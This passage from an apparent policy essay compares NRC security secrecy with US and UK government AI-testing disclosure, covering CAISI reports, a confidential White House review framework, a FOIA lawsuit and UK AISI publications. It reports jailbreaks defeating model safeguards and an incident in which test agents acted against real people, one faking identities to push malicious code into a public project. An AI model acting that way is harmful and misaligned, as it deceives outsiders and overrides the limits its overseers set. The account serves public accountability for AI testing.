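The case for secrecy is strongest for the NRC's security inspections, which test guards, alarms and access controls. Some are force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team plays the attackers. The NRC sends Congress a yearly report on the results and publishes an unclassified version. According to beSpacific, a research blog, inspectors carried out 298 security inspections at power reactors in 2006, including 21 force-on-force exercises. The report for that year lists 73 findings, 67 of them of very low significance.

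For a particular plant, the NRC normally tells the public only whether a security finding was Green or worse. The company receives the details so it can fix the problem. Few people would want the NRC to publish the location of an unguarded gate, but with so little information, outsiders can't tell whether a plant keeps failing in the same way or whether inspectors rated a serious weakness too leniently.

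The NFS order is a rare public example of such findings. Two days after the spill, the company did not meet requirements in a force-on-force exercise. Two guards had deliberately failed to search a vehicle, and on four occasions the company had not properly secured or attended its nuclear material. The NRC was able to publish these failures in 2007 because it no longer considered them current security issues. It could probably publish many other old findings in outline once companies have fixed the faults.

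Some outsiders can see information that is withheld from the public. In July 2007, House committee staff with security clearances read the classified letter that had prompted the NRC's secrecy at Erwin. Congress can also ask GAO to investigate. In 2005, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that the NRC's security standards for NFS and BWX Technologies were inadequate. Under Pierson's guide, staff were to reply that the requirements had always been stringent and that the NRC could not describe the latest measures in detail. According to the group, GAO later confirmed the group's finding. Few members of the public could have settled the dispute, because the evidence was secret.

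People who want to challenge a licence may also get access to withheld records. The NRC (2007) proposed procedures for giving potential parties to a hearing, and their representatives, access to sensitive unclassified records and Safeguards Information. Two years later, its *Notice of Receipt of License Renewal Application from Nuclear Fuel Services* included procedures for access to the sensitive unclassified records. Opponents could then use withheld material to prepare their contentions, whereas in February 2007 they could not learn that there was an order to challenge.

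### Telling protective from self-protective secrecy

Secrecy is protective if it keeps useful information from an attacker, and self-protective if it mainly spares an agency or company from criticism, though the same redaction can do both. The Erwin and Oconee cases suggest three questions for distinguishing the two purposes.

One test for withholding a fact is whom it would help. Attackers benefit most from locations, layouts, schedules and unrepaired defences. In AI testing, a working method for defeating a model's safeguards would be similar. Attackers gain much less from learning that a company missed a deadline or that the NRC dropped a violation, while the plant's workers and neighbours have good reason to want to know. At Erwin, the NRC could have withheld the layout of the uranium room and published the order. In the cracked pump case, it could redact the pump's location and disclose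 the crack, the thirty-day limit and the decision to wait until October.

Secrecy offers little protection if attackers can easily learn of the hazard. Anyone with a map could see a large dam upstream of Oconee, though not how high the water would rise at the plant. Secrecy can also hide delay when the company and the agency have known about a hazard for years without fixing it. Oconee raises that suspicion, but a flood estimate remains useful to an attacker for as long as the flood wall is too low, so an agency's slowness can prolong its excuse for secrecy. Setting a fixed date to reconsider each redaction would help, because officials would have to explain why the hazard was still there.

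When the NRC withholds safety information, someone with no stake in the plant or the agency's reputation should see the full record and be free to publish a conclusion, even if the evidence stays secret. Naval Reactors saw the risk at Erwin clearly, but it was the plant's main customer. Perkins and his colleagues knew the Oconee evidence well, but they worked for the agency they were criticising. Cleared congressional staff, GAO auditors or an inspector general are better placed. They can also test the claim that harmless facts become dangerous in combination, which requires seeing all of those facts. After the committee's staff looked into the Erwin policy, members of both parties accepted the original security concern but still concluded that the NRC had withheld too much.

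A bad result on these questions does not prove a cover-up. The Erwin order does badly on the first question, but the evidence suggests that staff applied an overbroad rule too mechanically. Motive matters in deciding whether to discipline an official, but the public needs the record whatever the motive was.

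## US government AI testing, from published reports to a confidential framework

The NRC must publish its records unless it has a specific reason not to, though it has sometimes ignored that rule. No comparable rule has ever applied to the US government's AI testers. They published some results voluntarily, and in June 2026 the White House reportedly told them to stop publishing.

### Reports on named models

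In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. The agreements set no standard for models to meet and gave the institute no power to delay a release.

The first report appeared that November. The institute and its British counterpart had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's models. The American testers measured a success rate of 32.5% on a public set of hacking exercises, just below the best comparison model's 35%. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around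 a model's safeguards. Most worked, so the model answered questions it should have refused. The testers added that other companies' models had shown the same weakness.

The report was useful to outsiders because it named a product that people were using, included an unflattering result and relied partly on exercises that other researchers could repeat. The testers also warned that their findings were preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources. But the report did not disclose what changes the institute had suggested to Anthropic or whether Anthropic had made them, and it did not specify what result would have been bad enough to advise against release. It was also published four weeks after the model's release. A second report, on OpenAI's o1, came out about two weeks after that model's full release in December. Buyers and researchers could learn from both reports,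 but outsiders could not use them to contest a release before it happened.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. That September, it published a much harsher evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on that model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

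DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them without the company's consent and publish bad results without risking its access. The government also had a political reason to publicise the results, and Lutnick used their release to warn against relying on foreign AI. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but CAISI was freer to criticise DeepSeek than companies whose cooperation it needed. There are too few reports to tell whether it treated those companies more gently.

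### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

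CAISI published a handful of public reports on named models, including the two from 2024 and the one on DeepSeek. One report may cover several evaluations, since the DeepSeek report covered three models, but most of the 40 evaluations almost certainly led to no public report. NIST never claimed that all 40 were published, though some later accounts have treated them that way.

The terms of the testing make its results more sensitive. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to discuss one. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The agreements are also meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that hears of a weakness can decide whether to fix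 it.

### The June order and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order set up two separate processes. In the first, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must create "a classified benchmarking process". It will measure models' cybersecurity capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share these assessments with developers and researchers.

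The second process is a voluntary framework that agencies had 60 days to write. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered and give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before release. Selected "trusted partners" can then use the model before the public does.

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. The article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, names one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The same people said the White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google,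 Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models for the government's own use.

The White House did not deny the main claim when the Journal asked, and in November the Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The motive is less certain. The Journal's sources described a contest over who would control testing, in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to carry more weight. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

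The administration's public explanation was brief. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and said Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Her statement may explain why more agencies became involved, but not why a civilian agency should stop publishing the kind of reports it had published before.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 30. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let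 CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He did not raise the possibility that testers might go easy on American companies.

Developers objected too. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and published a policy paper calling for CAISI to get more money and responsibility. This is evidence against the idea that the industry wanted CAISI sidelined. But OpenAI had other reasons to prefer CAISI. The two had worked together for nearly two years, and security agencies might be quicker to judge a model risky and delay its release. OpenAI also seems to have been defending CAISI's role more than its freedom to publish. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow companies down.

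On this evidence, the halt was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The reported pressure came from security officials, and at least one leading developer was lobbying in support of CAISI while those officials were restraining it. But a regulator can become easier to capture for reasons unrelated to industry. When CAISI stopped publishing, outsiders lost their main way to notice if it later softened a finding.

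### A framework that only companies could read

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but would not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited companies to a briefing on August 4. Semafor reported that morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen any details, and that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join the framework without knowing its terms.

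Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from the news outlet Axios, which spoke to people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that sued for the text, summarises that reporting. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it apparently doesn't define either condition clearly. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the company's own employees have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model together.

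If the reporting is accurate, the process is serious in some respects. Restricting a company's access to its own product for a month is more than CAISI's earlier agreements are known to have required. But outsiders can't verify the reporting or check whether officials apply the terms equally to every company.

In September, CBS News reported that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but readers had only the company's account of how the review went. In December, UK AISI published its own results on Astra and a successor, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

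Suppose that on the twentieth day of a review, testers find that a simple trick gets a new model to write working malware. The developer asks to launch on schedule and promises a fix within a month. An official agrees, perhaps reasonably, since rival models may already be just as easy to misuse. The case resembles the earlier example of the cracked pump, with a launch date in place of a refuelling date. Under 2024 practice, a published report might have disclosed the weakness some weeks after the launch, though probably not the request or the promise. Under the framework, the government and the developer could keep all of this confidential.

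Officials could also put pressure on a company. In its *Complaint* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy alleges that on June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic then suspended worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The complaint adds that the bureau had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model, and that it lifted the controls on June 30. It also alleges, "on information and belief" (a legal phrase for a claim the plaintiff has not confirmed), that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted.

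These claims affect how voluntary the reviews are. A developer can still formally decline a review, but it may hesitate if the same government can take its models off the market in an afternoon. Secrecy then hides possible favours to a company as well as possible threats against one, because an outsider who sees only that a model came out early or late can't distinguish either from an honest safety decision.

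### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy, which says its mission is to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, filed FOIA requests with four agencies. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for the framework's full text, records identifying the companies taking part or considered for it, and records of its legal basis. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a software vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House had launched in July with AI companies' help.

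FOIA normally allows an agency 20 working days to respond. The group asked for faster treatment because new models come out every few weeks, so officials may have applied the rules to several of them by the time an ordinary request succeeds. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search the records. On September 1, the group sued that office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

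In its complaint, Protect Democracy alleges that the government is running "a secret de facto regulatory regime" without identifying any law that authorises it. The group argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they don't know about. It asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by September 30 and to list each record they withheld, with the reason. The list would show outsiders which withheld records exist, much as ADAMS entries and the NRC's audit summaries do for some records that outsiders can't read.

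The group also raised political donations as a possible route to capture. It fears they could influence which developers get favourable treatment, but offers no evidence that they have. Its August request cites Wall Street Journal reporting that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies, including AI companies, give to his political causes. Gordon and Hafer could test a similar suspicion about nuclear plants because the companies' political spending and the NRC's inspection data were both public, but nobody can do the same for AI testing while the reviews are secret.

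By September 15, the Office of Science and Technology Policy had released the first records, 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, published some of the blank pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He could learn little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

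Later that month, the two sides reached an agreement. But in November, the cyber director's office wrote to the group declining to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NPR's request for the Energy Department's reactor orders had been more successful, though the department had already said it planned to publish them.

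Other groups asked for the framework without going to court. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote to the White House urging it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works at the center, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House did not respond to the network's repeated requests for comment.

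### Who directs the testers

CAISI was also losing its leaders. In April 2026, the White House asked its new director to resign within days of his starting. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was asked to leave because of the administration's feud with that company, according to Hindustan Times. His successor left after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on November 8.

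In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats the claim and gives the official reason, which was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, they were already helping to run the agency before the June order.

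AP then reported, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, that CAISI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

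Nobody has shown that the White House altered a test result. But a change would be hard to detect, because an informal reporting line leaves few records and nobody outside government has recent reports to check for a change in tone. NRC commissioners have also lost some of their independence since 2025, but they still sign published votes, while a CAISI scientist who disagreed with an edited finding would have no comparable way to object publicly.

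The administration has also asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. In September, Trump and several large developers signed a voluntary accord on what he called "tremendous self-policing". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told AP that it was unclear what government testing was for if companies were also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports milestones that officials and the signatories agreed on December 3, none of which is a public report. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

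### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

The government classifies a record when it judges that disclosure would damage national security, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. Much of the secrecy around AI testing instead involves unpublished records, which officials have not released, though the June order makes it easy to confuse unpublished records with classified ones.

The order explicitly makes the benchmarking process classified. An attacker might learn something from the exact tests or the threshold that triggers a review, and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Protect Democracy does not ask for this material.

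The framework appears to be unclassified, since the order doesn't call for it to be classified and officials showed it to private companies. According to the complaint, the unnamed White House official who confirmed its completion told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material merely because it was unclassified. FOIA does allow agencies to withhold some unclassified records under its exemptions for internal deliberation and confidential business information, but neither exemption obviously covers the finished text of a programme that the government has put into effect.

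Some of CAISI's testing may take place in classified facilities, and the NSA's director controls the sharing of results from the classified benchmarks. But CAISI published its reports on Claude, o1 and DeepSeek, and the June instruction reportedly applied to all its model assessments. Such a blanket halt resembles the NRC's policy on the Erwin papers, which the commissioners later replaced with redaction.

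In November 2026, another government body, GAO, published results from covert tests it had run that spring on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours, each model helped plan either a car bomb or a drone attack on the electrical grid, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Outside experts confirmed that the plans would work. GAO withheld its prompts, the attack recipes and which model had produced which plan.

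The public could therefore learn that the safeguards on four well-known products had failed, but not which company's had failed worst. That is much less than CAISI revealed about Claude in 2024. GAO tested ordinary commercial products without telling the developers and had no agreement to protect. CAISI can't simply copy that approach, because it depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for versions without safeguards.

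### Why the NRC's duties do not apply

The NRC's openness comes from several separate legal duties, almost none of which apply to CAISI. The Sunshine Act does not cover CAISI, which has no multi-member head, or the officials who run the framework, who are spread across departments and the White House. These officials can meet without announcing it or keeping a transcript, and they have no commissioners' votes to publish.

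CAISI also has no licence docket. Turkey Point's owner had to apply to the NRC for a higher temperature limit, which gave outsiders a file to read. A developer needs no licence to release a model, so the public has no application to read and opponents have no hearing to join. The NRC's document rule, section 2.390, covers only the NRC's own records.

There is also no requirement to write up a finding. NRC inspectors measure plants against binding requirements, but no federal law sets the level of cyber capability or the quality of safeguards that would make a model unlawful to release. A CAISI tester can describe what a model did but cannot cite a violation or rate it on a scale like the NRC's colours. Even if CAISI published everything, it would be hard to compare one company's treatment with another's, as GAO did for the NRC's four regions.

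Notice-and-comment rules offer little help because the government can argue that a voluntary framework is not binding and so needs no public notice. The Energy Department avoided public comment on its reactor orders in a similar way.

That leaves FOIA, which covers CAISI and the offices that Protect Democracy sued. But FOIA is slow, and if a developer shows testers a document only on its own computers, there may be nothing to request, as with the portals that reactor owners run for the NRC. Congress can demand more, and in August members began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. Congress could also require publication by law. Until it does, whoever is in charge decides whether CAISI publishes, which is why officials could end the reports with an instruction rather than a rule change.

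### The five kinds of openness

The table scores American testing on the five things that a regulator can open, before and after the June order.

| | August 2024 to May 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Partly open: CAISI announced its agreements in outline and used some public tests | Closed: the benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished |
| Company submissions | Closed, apart from what developers published themselves | Closed, apart from what developers publish themselves |
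| Deliberation | Closed | Closed: the first FOIA release was almost entirely redacted |
| Findings | Partly open: a handful of reports on named models, out of more than 40 evaluations | Closed: CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing |
| Reasons for decisions | Little to explain, because CAISI made no release decisions | Closed: officials now make decisions but do not publish their reasons |

Even at its most open, CAISI published only a small share of its results, usually after the model was on sale, and never disclosed what a company had asked for or what the testers had advised. The testers could have quietly accommodated a company in 2024 without anyone outside noticing.

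The bottom row has changed the most in practice. CAISI used to measure models and leave every decision to the developer, so it had few decisions to explain. Under the June order, officials decide whether a model is covered and which trusted partners can use it first. Early access to a powerful model could be worth a great deal to a bank or a software company. Protect Democracy reports that the White House has refused to name the partners or to say whether any of them is a foreign government.

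Even if the group wins everything it asked for, only part of this will become public. The group's requests cover the framework's text, participants and legal basis, but not what testers found in any model.

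## The UK AI Security Institute and publication by choice

The British government's testers kept publishing after their American counterparts reportedly stopped. In 2026, UK AISI reported on several models by name, including results that Anthropic and OpenAI probably didn't welcome. It published by choice, since British law doesn't require the institute to release its findings. The law also doesn't require developers to let the institute test anything.

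### Access by agreement

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its access to models depends on promises made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and others agreed to collaborate on safety testing. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that by the following spring it had tested a frontier model before release, but doesn't name the model. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) still described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

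The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, a way to train the model further, and regular discussions with the engineers who know it best. AISI has received some of this access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the testers often could not train models further, which is one reason their results may understate what a model can do.

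Developers also control how much time the testers get. In 2024, UK AISI was trying out three levels of testing: automated tests that took a few days, tests with some manual work that took one to two weeks, and full attempts by experts to break a model that took several weeks. If a developer provides a model ten days before launch, UK AISI can't finish the third level in time. Outsiders who read that UK AISI tested a model therefore can't assume the test was thorough.

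In return, the institute aims to report its findings to developers before release, gives each company detailed results on its own model, and helps fix weaknesses. It keeps its full methods to itself so that nobody can manipulate the tests. In 2024, it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security, so a company may not see everything either.

In its first policy on testing, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" but "a secondary check". It does not designate any system as safe, and it leaves release decisions to the developer. Eight months later, it added that the science was not mature enough for certification. When the NRC rates an inspection finding White, the plant can expect another inspection. But a bad result from UK AISI does not oblige anyone to act, so publicity is one of the few consequences it can have.

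### Who decides what to publish

Under its 2024 policy, the Institute will publish only "a select portion" of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The policy sets no criteria for choosing that portion, no deadline, and no duty to disclose that an unpublished result exists. It also describes no procedure for AI developers like the NRC's, which requires a reactor owner who wants a trade secret withheld to mark the pages and swear that disclosure would cause harm.

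Neither the 2024 policy nor *Early lessons* addresses whether a developer may read a report before publication or object to it, and the answer does not appear to be public. Some form of review seems likely, because the institute can't easily protect a company's proprietary information without asking the company what is proprietary. Testers would also want someone to catch any mistake in their description of a safeguard. But outsiders can't tell whether developers can only check drafts for errors and secrets, can veto publication, or can do neither. The NRC lets companies see some findings early, but under a written instruction that anyone can read.

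### Colours, trends and names

In May 2024, the institute published results on five models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to the institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, Green complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful questions even when testers asked directly. With basic jailbreaks, every model in the published results complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. On software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, Purple and Blue succeeded 20% to 40% of the time and Green less than 10%.

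Readers could learn that weak safeguards were common across the industry and that Green was unusually likely to answer harmful questions, but not who made Green. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* (2024) reported that the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested. Green's maker had received its detailed results and could act on them, but its customers couldn't ask whether it had. Every developer could let the public assume that Green was another company's model.

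Yellow is missing from the published jailbreak results. The post says that some tests covered only the most capable models, but not whether that is why Yellow was left out. The testers may not have tried to jailbreak it, or may have tried and not published the result.

Later that year, UK AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in its joint reports with CAISI. In December 2025, it went back to anonymizing results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems and does not "label specific models or companies". Many of the report's charts use a line to trace the best score by any model so far. That line does not show models that never took the lead or new versions that perform worse than the old ones.

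Customers would most like to see names attached to the findings on safeguards. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. Breaking one model took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known trick, while breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Even among very recent releases, basic jailbreaks worked on some models, while others took specialists many hours to break. The AI Security Institute attributed the difference mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences and where it chose to use them.

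Because the results are pooled, the public knows that some developers were doing much less than others but not which ones, and every developer can claim to be one of the careful ones. The institute could use pooling to hide one company's poor record, or the advice it gave that company and the company's reply. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the aim as a clear picture of what frontier systems can do. Pooled results serve that aim well, but they can't be used to check whether the institute treats one company more gently than another. GAO could compare the NRC's regional offices only because it knew which region each finding came from.

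Reports in 2026 were more specific. That April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered a model Anthropic had announced on the 7th. The model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute noted that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

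Results like these also show readers how quickly the pooled figures went out of date. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

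The April report showed what one Anthropic product could do, how often, and under what conditions, but it covered only cyber capabilities. The public could not learn from it how well the product's safeguards held up, how much the product could help with biology, or what the testers advised Anthropic to change. A high hacking score may also help a developer, since companies that defend networks may want to buy that ability. By contrast, a developer gains nothing from a report that its safeguards failed in ten minutes, and UK AISI published that result without naming the developer.

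The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, published in July 2026, a month after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The two organizations found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber capability.

### The July 2026 incident

In August 2026, UK AISI published an account of a test that had gone wrong. In the test, AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act over many steps, attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The testers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

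In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting the code, but the volunteer refused.

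The institute also published how many runs each of the two models had, so readers can work out rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates need careful interpretation because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The institute warned that it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

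Security staff had noticed unusual traffic on July 28. Within about an hour they stopped the runs and isolated the machines, and the institute cut off internal access to its most capable models. It informed GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this had happened, worked with the company to clean up what the agents had left behind, and contacted others affected. It found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and search past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, though they had not yet agreed on its scope. Anthropic said it would assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself. In October, UK AISI published posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

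UK AISI reported its own mistakes, including some that an institute concerned mainly with its reputation would have left out. Some of its instructions had misled agents into believing that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and was slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

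The report is good evidence that UK AISI will publish findings that embarrass the companies it depends on, but this incident would have been hard to keep quiet. The attempt to plant code took place on a public website, where a volunteer had already spotted it, and the institute had to tell GitHub. Both companies had recently disclosed similar incidents, so one more probably did them less damage. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show how powerful the new tools were. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's long list of its own mistakes, though alarming findings can sometimes help to sell a product. The institute recorded that it had notified GitHub before publication, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI had seen the text.

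A September 28 report may be a better test. In it, UK AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. No outsider had been attacked and no website had a record of the attacks, so the institute could have withheld the finding with much less risk.

### Seven reports and thirteen silences

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries on its blog had named only five. The rest appeared under colour names, in pooled results, or perhaps not at all. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an unnamed model was never tested or was tested and did badly.

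The choice of which results to publish can matter a lot. Suppose there are 20 models on the market, and a model fails if an expert can break its safeguards within an hour. Institute A tests seven models and publishes every result. Institute B tests ten and publishes all six passes but only one of the four failures.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 7 | 10 |
| Failures found | 1 | 4 |
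| Reports published | 7 | 7 |
| Failures published | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate that readers see | 14% | 14% |
| Failure rate among tested models | 14% | 40% |
| Models without a report | 13 | 13 |
| Likely failures among those 13 | About 2 | About 7 |

The last row assumes that untested models fail as often as tested ones. For Institute B, it consists of the three hidden failures plus four of the ten untested models. The chance that a model with no report has weak safeguards is about one in seven under Institute A and better than even under Institute B. Both institutes have published the same number of reports with the same results, so a customer can't tell which chance applies.

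Disclosing the number of tests would help a great deal. If Institute B disclosed that it had tested ten models, readers would see that three results were missing and that the failure rate among tested models was between 10% and 40%. If it also named the three, silence would no longer protect their developers, because customers would start to assume the worst. Any developer with a decent result would then want it published.

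There is no evidence that UK AISI behaves like Institute B. It may leave results unpublished because they are dull, because staff are busy, or because they would help an attacker. The bias could even run the other way, since striking results attract attention and may help an institute's budget. But UK AISI has the same freedom as the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, which could hide evidence but not forge it. A developer that wanted a favour from UK AISI would only need it to publish nothing, as it already does for most of its tests.

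UK AISI already has much of what it would need to fix this. Before a test begins, staff write down the methods and draft the form of the report, a practice they call preregistration. They also give each pre-deployment exercise a code name. Medical researchers register clinical trials in public partly so that others will notice if the results never appear. UK AISI preregisters mainly to control quality under time pressure, and the 2024 account doesn't mention a public register. The institute could publish a list of its tests, without results, once each model was on sale.

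### Voluntary testing or a legal duty

The best defence of the institute's discretion over what to publish is that it won access that no law then required. In 2024, the British government had chosen not to legislate, arguing that premature or overly broad rules could damage innovation, so the institute could not compel developers to cooperate. It offered them useful findings and confidentiality, and in return they let it test models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed. The institute says developers keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous, reproducible and based on real risks. That may be true, but it probably also helps that companies can expect most bad results to stay private. A promise to publish everything might have driven some of them away.

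This argument makes a stronger case for confidential results than for confidential tests. A developer has good reason to hide an unreleased model, but much less reason after launch. Access that depends on goodwill also has limits, as the testers found when they could not train models further.

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, argued in *Safety first?* that UK AISI's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new statutory powers to replace voluntary testing. It also wanted more tests of AI in particular uses, run with the relevant sector regulators, because testing a model's general abilities reveals only part of the risk of using it in a hospital or a bank.

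The government that took office that July said it would seek legislation imposing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. By autumn 2026, Parliament had not passed a law requiring them to submit to testing. UK AISI's approach remained cooperative. In a post that October on best practice for frontier developers, it described how it would work with industry and others to develop the practices it considered most urgent.

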